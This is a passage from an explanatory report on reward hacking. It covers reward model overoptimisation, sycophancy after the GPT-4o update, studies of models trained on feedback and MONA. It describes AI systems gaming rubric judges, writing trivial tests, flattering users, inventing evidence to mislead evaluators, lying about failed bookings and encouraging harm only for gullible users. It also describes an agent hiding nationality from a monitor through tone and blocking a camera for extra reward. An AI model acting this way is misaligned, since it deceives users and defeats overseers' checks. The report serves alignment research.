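Measuring that second problem takes a very large number of human judgements. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human judges with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters, which labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimised a language model against each of these proxies and checked the results with the gold model.

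The proxy score kept climbing, while the gold score rose and then fell. With *d* as the square root of the KL divergence, these curves fitted the gain in gold score:

- **Best-of-*n*:** R(*d*) = *d*(α − β*d*)
- **Reinforcement learning:** R(*d*) = *d*(α − β ln *d*)

Here α sets the early gain and β sets how sharply the curve bends down (this β is unrelated to the penalty). The best-of-*n* curve peaks at *d* = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at *d* = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to zero at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of its peak. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* curve using data up to *n* = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to *n* = 60,000.

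Larger proxies had a smaller β, so their curves bent down later. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. At any given distance from the starting model, the gold score was the same with or without the widely used KL penalty, so the penalty only did what stopping early would have done. Gao and colleagues warned that this result might depend heavily on their settings.

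### Why the true score turns down

The proxy score rises because training pushes directly on it. Random error in the proxy explains why the gold score rises more slowly, but not why it falls. If quality and error both follow bell curves and are independent, each extra point of proxy score brings on average

Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error))

points of real quality. With equal variances that is half a point, the same selection effect that made Arthur overrate its choices. It is always positive, so something else must cause the downturn.

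In an example adapted from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026), a starting model gives a good answer 49% of the time, a fair one 49% and a bad one 2%. Their true quality is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The reward model scores them 3, 1 and 4, ranking the two common answers correctly but badly overrating the rare one. Ideal training with penalty β multiplies each answer's probability by e^(score/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1.

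| Penalty β | KL divergence | Share of bad answers | Average proxy score | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0 | 2% | 2.0 | 0.74 |
| 1 | 0.37 | 9% | 2.9 | 0.82 |
| 0.5 | 0.84 | 23% | 3.2 | 0.78 |
| 0.25 | 2.30 | 69% | 3.7 | 0.55 |

At first, training mostly replaces fair answers with good ones. Once the fair answers are nearly gone, the only way to raise the score further is to give more bad answers.

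Gao and colleagues expected something similar to explain most of the fall in their own curves. In their example, longer answers are always better in the training data, so a reward model may learn to rate longer answers higher without limit. Training then lengthens answers past the point where extra length improves them.

An imperfect proxy doesn't have to produce this curve. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a reward model that scores every answer too high by the same amount still ranks them correctly and does no harm. The damage depends on whether the errors favour bad answers.

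### Rare, enormous errors

How much a KL penalty can help depends on how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) distinguishes light-tailed errors, whose frequency falls at least exponentially with their size (as in a bell curve), from heavy-tailed errors, whose frequency falls more slowly than any exponential.

Suppose instead that, for any *t* above 1, the reward model overrates one answer in *t*³ by more than *t*. Most of these errors are small. Suppose training then makes answers with errors above some threshold *t* more common, until they make up a fraction 10/*t* of all answers, without changing the proportions of the other answers relative to each other.

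| Error above | Share before training | Share after training | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in a million | 10% | 1.06 |
| 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 1% | 0.15 |
| 10,000 | 1 in a trillion | 0.1% | 0.02 |

The average proxy score rises by about 15 in each row. In the last row, 999 of every 1,000 answers are unchanged, so real quality is almost the same and the KL penalty is close to zero. If the errors were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, gaining the same 15 points from error would require a KL divergence of more than 110.

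Kwa and colleagues proved that, in general, when errors are heavy-tailed, some policies have an arbitrarily high proxy score and a KL divergence close to zero, but no more real value than the starting model. When errors are light-tailed and independent of real value, relaxing the KL penalty makes real value rise without limit, provided that real value has no upper bound. The first result shows only that such policies exist, and Kwa and colleagues thought ordinary training probably wouldn't find them.

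The two open reward models examined looked light-tailed. In a search for token sequences with unusually high rewards, using the best sequence found in 1% of answers would have added about 13 nats of KL divergence and raised the average reward by only about 0.02.

Kwa and colleagues suspected that Gao and colleagues' gold scores fell because the reward model's errors were not independent of answer quality. In an example based on theirs, quality follows a bell curve, and the reward model makes errors only on middling answers. These errors average zero, but some are large. A system that keeps only answers with extremely high scores will end up with middling ones, because a large error on a middling answer is far more likely than an extraordinary answer.

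Capping the reward rules out the heavy-tailed problem, but several groups have since trained models on scores that can't exceed 100% and still found overoptimisation.

### Rubrics and language-model judges

Many developers now replace the learned reward model with a general language model that grades answers against a rubric, a list of criteria written for each question. The reward is the weighted share of criteria that the language model marks as met.

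In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models on medical and science questions, with answers graded by either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a stronger one (GPT-OSS-120B). A panel of three frontier models then checked the grades. Under the weak judge, the panel unanimously rejected 39% of newly credited medical criteria early in training and 65% by the end. In science, the figure rose from 63% to 75%. Typically, the judge had accepted an answer that met only part of a criterion or was merely on the right topic. On HealthBench, a separate medical test, the model's score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450.

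With the stronger judge, the panel rejected 15% to 28% of new credits, and the share didn't grow. The problem was now the rubric. On medical questions, frontier models using the rubric rated the trained model's answers higher than the original model's on 85.8% of prompts. When the same models judged overall quality without the rubric, they rated the original's answers higher on 78.4%. The trained model's answers were more complete, but also longer and less accurate. About 90% of the rubric's weight rewarded things an answer should contain, and less than 9% penalised things it should avoid.

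In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) found the familiar rise and fall in gold scores with a newer gold judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6. On medical questions, the model's gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score climbed to 72%. On science questions, the gold score fell 21.5 points from its peak. Strictness alone would not explain these declines, because a stricter judge would have given lower scores throughout training.

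In these studies, nobody knew the judge's faults beforehand. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted a known fault in the judge, a bonus for an irrelevant feature such as self-praise. The model exploited it in six of eight settings, starting between training steps 68 and 478. One model scored 42.8 on HealthBench before training. Training with the clean judge raised this to 47.4, but training with the self-praise bonus lowered it to 36.1.

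The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) also reports overoptimisation in best-of-*n* selection and in methods that train directly on preferences, so dropping the separate reward model doesn't avoid the problem.

### What the remedies achieved

More data helps, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, repeated the gold-model experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. Their theory puts the best achievable gain at roughly

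√min(ln *M*, *K*),

where *M* is the number of comparisons and *K* is the permitted KL divergence. By this formula, 500 times as many comparisons raise the ceiling by about 40%. The measured peaks followed the predicted shape closely. The formula also gives developers a rule for *K*, which should grow with the logarithm of the data. Any further optimisation gains nothing and may do harm.

Fresh labels help more than additional labels on old answers because they cover the answers the model now gives. If Gao and colleagues' curve restarted with each new reward model, four rounds of labelling would quadruple the best gain. They expected this pattern to stop holding after some number of rounds, and it seems to stop early. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi ran four rounds in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025), using a gold model to supply the labels. Overoptimisation decreased from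 round to round, but for most methods the gains diminished after three rounds. Pooling the comparisons from every round worked much better than the alternatives.

Another remedy is to combine several reward models. Christiano and colleagues averaged theirs. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) also considers a more cautious rule, which gives each answer the lowest score any model predicts. If five models each independently overrate a certain kind of bad answer one time in ten, all five overrate it only once in 100,000. But models trained on similar data tend to make the same mistakes, and the lowest of five similar overestimates is still too high. Wolf and colleagues tried both the average and the minimum of the reward models from successive rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth round with either method.

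As a remedy, Yang and colleagues left out a random 30% to 50% of each rubric's criteria at every training step, so that no single criterion was always rewarded. This dropout raised their largest model's gold score late in training by up to 7 points in science and 2 in medicine, but made little difference to its peak score. In science, the ordinary run peaked at 67.5% and averaged 50.4% late in training, while the best run with dropout averaged 57.4% over the same late steps. Stopping the ordinary run at its peak would therefore have gained about 17 points, more than twice the gain from dropout. The gain would be a little smaller in practice, because the best of many noisy checkpoints looks better than it is.

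It is hard to know when to stop training. The training judge's score doesn't help, because it keeps rising, and Yang and colleagues' gold judge cost 20 times as much per word. Mahmoud and colleagues found a cheaper signal. They had the model write answers while it could see the rubric, then measured how much less likely it was to write the same answers when it could not. In every run, this gap stopped shrinking within 100 steps of the point where the panel's score peaked.

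Maier, Maier and David argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) that nobody can locate the turning point in advance, and that general-purpose AI therefore needs a fixed limit on optimisation. Gao and colleagues did predict peaks from fitted curves, but they had a gold model to fit the curves to. The argument is much harder to answer for a goal that nobody can measure, such as what people really want from an assistant.

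### Misprediction and optimisation together

In the gold-model experiments, the gold score serves as both the overseer's actual approval and the true quality of an answer. The experiments therefore have no overseer error, which Gao and colleagues call the main limitation of their work. All of the harm comes from prediction error, so a perfect proxy would have prevented it.

Yet in the three-answer example, the reward model is just as wrong about the bad answer before training as after it. In a test on pairs of different answers from the starting model, it would have ranked 92% of the pairs correctly. Training then made the one misjudged answer 35 times as common. So the system did harm both because it mispredicted its overseer and because it optimised for that prediction.

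The robot hand case is different because the raters did approve of what they saw. A reward model that predicted a high rating for the fake grasp was right, so the harm came from overseer error. More comparisons from the same camera angle would only have confirmed the mistake. Aouad and colleagues found that their results held even when random noise reversed a third of the labels. Random noise averages out over many comparisons, but this error would not, because every rater saw the same misleading picture.

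Mahmoud and colleagues' results include both kinds of harm. When the weak judge credited a criterion that the panel rejected, it mispredicted how a careful marker would apply the rubric. When the strong judge applied the rubric correctly and still rewarded worse answers, the rubric itself was at fault, which is closer to overseer error. On a seven-point scale, switching to the stronger judge cut the loss in overall quality from 2.26 points to 0.95 in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science. Eliminating much of the remaining loss would require a better rubric.

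## Chatbots trained on user ratings

ChatGPT users can give each reply a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. These clicks come from the people who asked the questions, and a company can train on them without paying raters. But a user often clicks within seconds, without knowing whether the reply is right. A chatbot can therefore earn real approval through sycophancy, which means telling users what they like to hear at the expense of accuracy or their interests.

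### The GPT-4o update

On Thursday 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then used in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users. The new version flattered people and, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, the company could see there was a problem, and that night staff changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday they started restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

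The update combined several changes, including fresher data and new ways to use memory and user feedback. One was an extra reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. During training, OpenAI scores each reply on several signals, such as correctness, safety and popularity with users, whose weights shape the model. OpenAI believed the changes together had weakened its main signal, which had held sycophancy in check, and that the clicks had probably made the shift toward sycophancy worse. It called this an early assessment and gave no figures for the effect of each change. OpenAI's earlier account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

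Changing the weights can cause this even if every signal is accurate. Suppose a user asks about a weak business plan. An honest reply scores 8 on the main signal and 4 on predicted clicks, while a gushing reply scores 5 and 9. If clicks have weight *w* and the main signal has weight 1 − *w*, the honest reply totals 8 − 4*w* and the gushing one 5 + 4*w*. The gushing reply has the higher total once *w* exceeds 37.5%.

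OpenAI's checks before the release mostly looked good. The model did well on offline tests, though none of them specifically measured sycophancy. The small group of users who were given the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI relied on the users' reactions and released it. The company later called this the wrong decision.

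Afterwards, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let problems with a model's behaviour block a launch even when A/B tests look good. It also planned to try some models on volunteers first and to give long-term satisfaction much more weight. It still described thumbs-up data as often useful, but Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o sycophancy post mortem*, thought using it at all was risky.

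### How a slight preference grows

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) worked out when training on human preferences makes a model agree more often with users' false beliefs. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, usually through a reward model.) With light training, this happens when replies that agree get a higher average reward than replies that correct the user. With heavier training, a few agreeing replies with very high rewards can be enough.

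Suppose a user states a false belief, and the starting model agrees with it in 20% of its replies. Raters mildly prefer agreement, choosing it over correction 60% of the time. The reward model learns this preference exactly, so agreeing replies score ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41 higher. Ideal training with a KL penalty of weight β then multiplies the odds of agreement by e^(0.41/β), or 1.5^(1/β).

| Penalty β | Replies that agree with the false belief |
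|---|---|
| No training | 20% |
| 1 | 27% |
| 0.5 | 36% |
| 0.25 | 56% |
| 0.1 | 94% |

Every prediction in this example is correct. The raters still prefer a correction 40% of the time, but only 6% of the most heavily trained model's replies include one.

To see how common such a preference is, Shapira and colleagues used factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's own. They had a model write 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each question, and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing replies scored higher on average for roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. When the researchers picked the highest-scoring of several ordinary replies, sycophancy rose on those questions and fell on the others, which were the majority. So preference training doesn't have to increase sycophancy.

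The paper also conjectures that a reward model becomes more sycophantic if the person who writes a question also rates the replies, because an independent rater may not share the writer's misconception. The paper's experiments did not test this, but thumbs-up clicks on a chatbot's replies come from the person who wrote the question.

### Evaluators with three minutes

Besides agreeing with users, a model could win approval by passing off wrong answers as right. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training makes models better at this. They used two models with about 7 billion parameters each, which was small for the time. One chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice, and the other wrote programs.

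People then judged outputs from before and after training without knowing which was which. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes per question, and 10 students with programming experience had ten minutes per program. Both groups earned more money for correct verdicts. The first two rows below differ in whether the reward model was trained on general chat preferences or on verdicts on this kind of task.

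| Task | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' real accuracy barely improved. The question-answering model learned to invent more convincing evidence, and the coding model's programs became harder to read. In one case, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full test set, compared with 58.3% for the untrained model's program.

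In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll inspected the code behind the question-answering results. They found that it cut the stories so short during training that, by their estimate, 86% to 88% of the questions became impossible to answer. The reward model didn't see the story at all, so it could only judge how an argument sounded. When they supplied the full stories and switched to a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They did this for only one of the reward models and did not repeat the human study.

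In a reply included in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues said that such cuts are common in popular training software. They had hidden the story from the reward model because real people can't check a long article for every answer. That is a fair reason to limit what the reward model sees, but not to hide the story from the model that has to answer, because a model that can't find the right answer can only improve its score by sounding better.

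The programming results are less open to this criticism, although Chandna and colleagues found that the code also cut off about a third of the programming prompts. They did not dispute that training on human feedback rewards models for misleading people, but they questioned how much this happens in ordinary training with paid raters.

### Two users in a hundred

Training a chatbot on users' ratings adds another danger, because the chatbot often has information about the user who will rate it. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training, over several rounds on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from other language models playing the users.

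In one setting, the booking tool failed where users couldn't see it, and the chatbot learned to tell them that the booking had gone through. In a therapy-like setting, it learned to encourage users who wanted to take drugs or commit violence. It also learned to play down the risks when users were undecided about a harmful action, and to agree with extreme political opinions.

Most real people would presumably not reward a therapist for encouraging drug use, so the researchers made only 2% of the therapy users "gameable", meaning willing to reward harmful encouragement. They gave these users a background suggesting they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to give those users harmful encouragement and everyone else sound advice.

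Suppose 2% of users are gameable and rate encouragement +1 and sound advice 0, while the rest rate encouragement −1 and sound advice +1. Encouraging everyone averages −0.96, giving everyone sound advice averages 0.98, and encouraging only the gameable users while giving the rest sound advice averages 1.00. A model that can't tell the users apart will therefore give them all sound advice, and the harm begins when it can predict each user's reaction and encourages the gameable ones.

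Such a model is also hard to detect. Its scores on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity hardly changed, probably because the tests didn't contain the cues that trigger the harmful behaviour. Adding safety data, even as 75% of the training examples, improved the test scores but did little to reduce that behaviour. When the researchers had another model remove harmful conversations from the training data, the chatbot stopped lying about bookings but learned to talk people out of travelling instead.

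Williams and colleagues acknowledge that some of their simulated users were unrealistic, so the experiments can't show how often this would happen with real users. The team got similar results with models of up to 27 billion parameters, which are small and old by 2026 standards.

### Sycophancy in newer models

Recent models rarely fail simple tests of sycophancy. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) reports small tests of models including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 nano. The tests measured, among other things, whether models accept a false premise or retract an answer when the user pushes back. The sycophancy rate was 0% in 22 of 24 combinations of model, test and prompting method.

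Chatbots trained on user ratings do worse in longer conversations. In *FIGS*, Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) had a language model play users who repeat a request, mention their feelings or push back, over five messages each. For example, a team lead with no evidence wants help accusing a colleague of missing a deadline on purpose. A reply can sympathise with the team lead's frustration and still pass the test, as long as it doesn't endorse the accusation.

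Pulipaka and colleagues tested eight widely used models and found that they tended to give in to the user under sustained pressure. The test probably overstates everyday sycophancy, because the researchers wrote two versions of each scenario and preferred the one that another model had failed. Telling the models to put facts first made them less sycophantic but also colder towards users, which the researchers count as a separate fault.

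Newer releases are not reliably less sycophantic. In *The Granularity Gap* (2026), the average sycophancy score of Google's Gemini models rose from 1.43 in generation 2.0 to 1.83 in generation 2.5, then fell to 1.48 in generation 3.0.

### What it does to users

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied the advice AI models give about personal conflicts. They gave 11 models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with them 51% of the time. In an example that The Decoder describes, a person had hung their rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The top human reply explained that visitors are supposed to take their rubbish home, whereas GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable".

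The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In one, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a critical chatbot. Those who talked to the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves about 25% more in the right and were about 10% less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its replies about 9% higher in quality and were 13% more inclined to use it again. Wen and colleagues also found higher approval alongside worse results, but in this experiment people were judging advice about their own lives.

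In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) reported a more reassuring result. They gave 1,500 people a range of decisions, such as how to invest or how much money to share, and asked which way each person was leaning. Some then talked to a chatbot, which offered 63% more arguments for the person's leaning than against it. Even so, the chat left people with opposite leanings 0.22 standard deviations closer together than those who had no chat. It slightly improved accuracy on questions with a right answer. Of 249 researchers asked to predict the effect, 82% expected people to move further apart.

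Cheng and colleagues compared a sycophantic chatbot with a critical one, while Conlon and Schwardmann compared a sycophantic chatbot with none. A flattering adviser can be more useful than no adviser and still be worse than an honest one. Conlon and Schwardmann also tried a more sycophantic version, which brought people together less and which users found less useful and less enjoyable. If that holds generally, training on clicks would make chatbots only as flattering as users enjoy, which may still be more flattering than is good for them.

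### A perfect predictor of the click

OpenAI doesn't say in its accounts how accurately its training predicted clicks, but the A/B test gives a good indication. If the reward signals had overestimated how much people would like the new GPT-4o, the test should have shown this, because real users were reacting to real replies. Those users liked the model, so a perfect predictor of their clicks would probably have led to much the same update, and most of the harm was overseer error.

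Users and OpenAI both made mistakes as overseers. OpenAI chose clicks as a target and then trusted the A/B test over its own testers. The users' mistake resembled that of the testers who approved dangerous commands for coding agents, but the users' approvals also helped to train the model.

The experiments support this classification. In Williams and colleagues' therapy setting, better prediction made the harm possible. In their programming task, Wen and colleagues rewarded the model when its program passed the two simplest tests, which was meant to imitate how people check code. This reward correlated with the evaluators' verdicts at 0.59, compared with 0.63 between two evaluators' verdicts and 0.49 between real correctness and the verdicts. A better model of the evaluators could hardly have helped. When the researchers rewarded real correctness instead, accuracy improved and the model misled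 people far less often.

Shapira and colleagues draw a similar conclusion from their theory. They call sycophancy "a feature of the preference distribution" rather than a failure of reward modelling.

### Approval on reflection

One could reply that the system should have predicted the judgment users would reach after checking the facts and thinking it over, rather than the momentary reaction that a click records. By that standard, the GPT-4o update's predictions were badly wrong.

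Let C be the momentary reaction and R the considered verdict. With P for predicted approval and V for real value, as before,

P − V = (P − C) + (C − R) + (R − V).

Suppose the gushing reply about the business plan has P = 9, C = 9, R = 3 and V = 2. The gap between P and V is 7 points, and 6 of them come from the difference between the click and the considered verdict. Those 6 points are overseer error if "actual approval" means the click, and prediction error if it means the considered verdict. The reply does the same harm either way, so defining approval as the considered verdict is only useful if developers can find out R and train on it.

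Developers can sometimes collect ratings from people who have more time or information. In Wen and colleagues' question-answering task, the correct answers came from three to five people who had no time limit. A traveller whose chatbot lied about a booking will find out at the airport, and a company could ask for a rating then. Gao and colleagues' reward models needed about 2,000 comparisons. At an hour of careful thought each, these would take one person about a year, which a large developer can easily afford.

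Part of the GPT-4o harm was also avoidable in this way. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, users complained that the model had become obsequious, and OpenAI agreed after monitoring it for two days. A slower, broader judgement was therefore available soon after the users' clicks. That judgement also had to cover the chatbot's overall behaviour, because a person may like each kind reply and still not want a chatbot that always agrees.

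Personal advice is harder, because the conversation can change the person who will later judge it. In Cheng and colleagues' study, participants were more convinced that they had been right after one chat with a sycophantic model, and users often described such models as "objective" or "fair". If a company asks them to rate the advice again a month later, their answer may still reflect the flattery. OpenAI's plan to reward long-term satisfaction has the same weakness, since people were more willing to return to the sycophantic chatbot. A system trained on such ratings would have an incentive to change the overseer's mind in order to gain approval, as Demski described.

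The considered verdict may also depend on how the person reflects. Someone who sleeps on a quarrel may judge the chatbot's advice differently from someone who hears the other side of the story. Cheng and colleagues used a forum's verdict as their standard, which shows what other people thought, not what the user would have concluded. Choosing a method of reflection again means choosing a target, and no method measures the last gap, R − V.

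To test where the idea works, researchers could randomly assign people with similar conflicts to a flattering or a critical chatbot, let everyone hear the other side of their conflict, and later ask them all to judge both chatbots' advice. If the two groups gave similar verdicts, a system would have a stable judgement to predict, and failing to predict it would be an ordinary prediction error. If each group still preferred the advice it had received, users' considered approval would depend on which chatbot they were assigned, and a system could make its own prediction come true through the advice it gave.

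## MONA: training on approval of each step

In January 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind published Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), a training method meant to remove an AI system's incentive to take steps that earn it better ratings later. For example, a chatbot might persuade its user to change their mind and later get a better rating for it. MONA descends from Christiano's approval-directed agent.

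Reward hacking occurs when an agent earns a high reward in a way its designers would not want. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) divides it into two kinds. In single-step reward hacking, one bad action earns a high reward, as when a chatbot flatters its user. Multi-step reward hacking takes at least two steps, none of which would be enough alone. For example, an agent might cover a sensor, which earns it nothing, and later collect rewards that the sensor would have prevented. The MONA method addresses only the multi-step kind, which the researchers expect to be more dangerous and harder to detect. Early steps can corrupt the evaluation of later ones, and a long series of steps can lead to situations that no human knows how to judge.

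### The two objectives

Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent to choose, in situation *s*ₜ, the action *a*ₜ that maximises

*r*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ) + E[γ*r*(*s*ₜ₊₁, *a*ₜ₊₁) + γ²*r*(*s*ₜ₊₂, *a*ₜ₊₂) + …].

This is the present reward plus the agent's expected later rewards, with γ (at most 1) reducing the weight of distant ones. An action that earns nothing now can still be worth taking if it leads to rewards later. Such agents learn to plan because later rewards count, and they learn to cover sensors for the same reason.

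MONA removes the expected later rewards and puts a forecast by the overseer in their place:

*r*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ) + *F*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ).

Here *F* is the overseer's estimate of how useful the step will be for the rest of the task. The optimisation is myopic (short-sighted) because later rewards do not affect how training adjusts the present step. The agent can still learn long plans, but only if the overseer sees why each step is useful.

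Suppose a coding agent writes tests and then a program, and the program's score is the share of those tests it passes. A judge rates the tests, and that rating counts a tenth as much as the program's score.

| First step | Weighted score for tests | Score for program | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough tests | 0.09 | 0.70 | 0.79 |
| Trivial tests | 0.07 | 1.00 | 1.07 |

Ordinary training favours trivial tests, because the 0.30 they gain in the second step outweighs the 0.02 they lose in the first. When MONA trains the first step, it compares only 0.09 for thorough tests with 0.07 for trivial ones, so it favours thorough tests.

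This works only if the overseer makes the forecast without seeing what the step leads to. An overseer who waited for the program's score and then used it to rate the tests would put the 0.30 back into *F*, and the agent would learn to write trivial tests again. The forecast can be as elaborate as the overseer likes, even a whole research project, as long as it doesn't use the results of the agent's real actions.

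Farquhar and colleagues prove a theorem about these incentives. They use a diagram whose arrows run from the agent's choice, through the states of the world, to the rewards that count in training. An agent has a "control incentive" over anything on a path from its choice to such a reward. At each step, an ordinary agent has a control incentive over the present state and reward and all later ones. A MONA agent has a control incentive over only the present state, the present reward and the overseer's present approval. It has no reason to arrange future approval, but it still has a reason to mislead the overseer now.

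### Tests, loans and a camera

The first experiment used the coding task from the example, with Gemini 1.5 Flash as the agent and 649 training problems. The model could already solve such problems, so the researchers told it to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement during training. Another copy of the model rated whether each test was correct but wasn't told to check whether the tests covered the whole problem. Both methods used the same rewards and differed only in whether later rewards affected earlier steps.

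After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent was writing trivial tests. When asked to sort a list, it wrote ten identical tests that used an already sorted list, and a program that returned its input unchanged. The MONA agent sorted the list. Over ten runs of each method, the ordinary agents scored higher on their own tests, but the MONA agents scored higher on tests the researchers had held back.

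In *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval* (Filan, 2025), the interviewer Daniel Filan questioned why MONA had worked here, since trivial tests are also correct and a judge of correctness should rate them just as highly. Lindner, one of MONA's developers, replied that the judge probably rated comprehensive tests slightly higher despite its instructions. The team had not tried rewarding correctness alone. If both kinds of test scored 0.09 in the table, MONA training would not favour the thorough ones. So the overseer must rate the hack's first step at least slightly below honest work, though it doesn't have to recognise the hack.

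In the second experiment, the same model reviewed invented loan applications. It summarised each application and then accepted or rejected it using only the summary. By design, the applicant's nationality predicted the right answer every time, while cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. The model was not supposed to use nationality, and a monitor penalised any mention of it in the summary.

A correct decision earned 1 and a wrong one −1, so an agent using only cash flow could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The MONA agent came close to that. The ordinary agent scored nearly perfectly by learning to convey nationality through the tone of its summaries, while the monitor's penalties stayed below 0.002 on a scale of 0 to 1. When the researchers changed only the nationality in an application, the ordinary agent's performance fell sharply, but the MONA agent's did not.

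In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the penalty and rewarded the agent for mentioning nationality. The agent still conveyed nationality indirectly, probably because the model already tended to avoid the subject before this training. So the monitor may not have taught the agent to hide what it was doing, and removing the penalty wouldn't guarantee honest notes.

The third experiment took place in a small grid with two boxes, a hole and a camera. The agent received a reward of 1 for each box it pushed into the hole and lost 0.01 per move. The researchers wanted it to push in only one box, and the episode ended when the camera detected this. But the agent could block the camera with one box and then push both into the hole. The second box added 1 to the reward, and even an episode of the maximum 50 moves lost only 0.5, so blocking the camera earned more reward whenever there was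 time for it.

In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) checked the released data from runs with a neural network. The ordinary agent hacked 91.5% of the time and did the intended task 7.7% of the time, while the MONA agent never hacked and did the task 99.9% of the time. MONA also retrained an agent that had started out always blocking the camera. This suggests that MONA changes what the agent has reason to do, and doesn't just keep it from discovering the hack.

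The team built all three tasks to make hacking easy to see. They also built a fourth, in which two agents bid against each other and could collude to keep prices low. Ordinary training did not produce stable collusion, so the experiment could not show whether MONA prevents it.

### Inaccurate forecasts and leaking ones

Farquhar and colleagues also used the grid to test how accurate the overseer's forecasts need to be. They started with perfect forecasts of how well an agent pushing in one box would do from each position, then added random noise. They also varied the horizon, which is how many steps ahead the training counts rewards, from one step (MONA) to the full episode (ordinary training).

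With noisier forecasts, the agent needed a longer horizon to finish the task reliably, but a longer horizon also made it more likely to block the camera. Even with a lot of noise, some intermediate horizon gave good performance without hacking. When the hack required more boxes, and therefore more steps, the safe horizon was longer. However, a developer won't know how many steps an undiscovered hack takes.

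Without a forecast, the agent needed a longer horizon to do anything useful, but it hacked its reward less than it did with very noisy forecasts. The forecast makes the agent competent, but most of the safety comes from the short horizon.

Forecasts that contain information about outcomes are worse than noisy ones. In a variation on the loan experiment, the researchers gave each summary to a fixed model and used the result of that model's decision as the approval. The agent couldn't coordinate with its later self in this setup, but it learned to sway the fixed model through the tone of its summaries, and nationality influenced the decisions again.

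A very good predictor can cause the same problem. If the overseer consulted a prediction market about each loan summary, traders might notice the hidden nationality and correctly forecast a high score without explaining why. The overseer would then approve the summary. The paper also proves that MONA with ideal forecasts finds the plan with the highest possible reward, which in the grid is to block the camera. The experiment avoided this by using forecasts for an agent that pushed in only one box.

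Filan described the dangerous overseer as one who knows enough to foresee that a step will pay off, but not enough to see that it does so by cheating. Somebody who can't foresee the payoff won't approve the step, and neither will somebody who sees the cheating. Filan's example was an AI that sets up a company whose forecast profits look excellent because of something sketchy that nobody has examined. Lindner agreed that this could happen, especially with prediction markets, but thought that people who imagine the future for themselves would rarely be in that position. The team has no general method for avoiding it.

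### The price of Move 37

In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo played Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. AlphaGo's move 37 in the second game looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. AlphaGo could learn such moves because its training rewarded winning, whether or not anyone understood how it won. A MONA agent would have needed an overseer who rated the move highly before seeing the result, and Farquhar and colleagues think learning such a move would be difficult or impossible for the agent.

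MONA gives up high-scoring plans that the overseer can't understand. Such a plan may be a discovery, or it may exploit a mistake in the scoring, and the overseer can't tell which. Go doesn't have this problem because winning is the whole aim, so a move that wins is good even if it is baffling.

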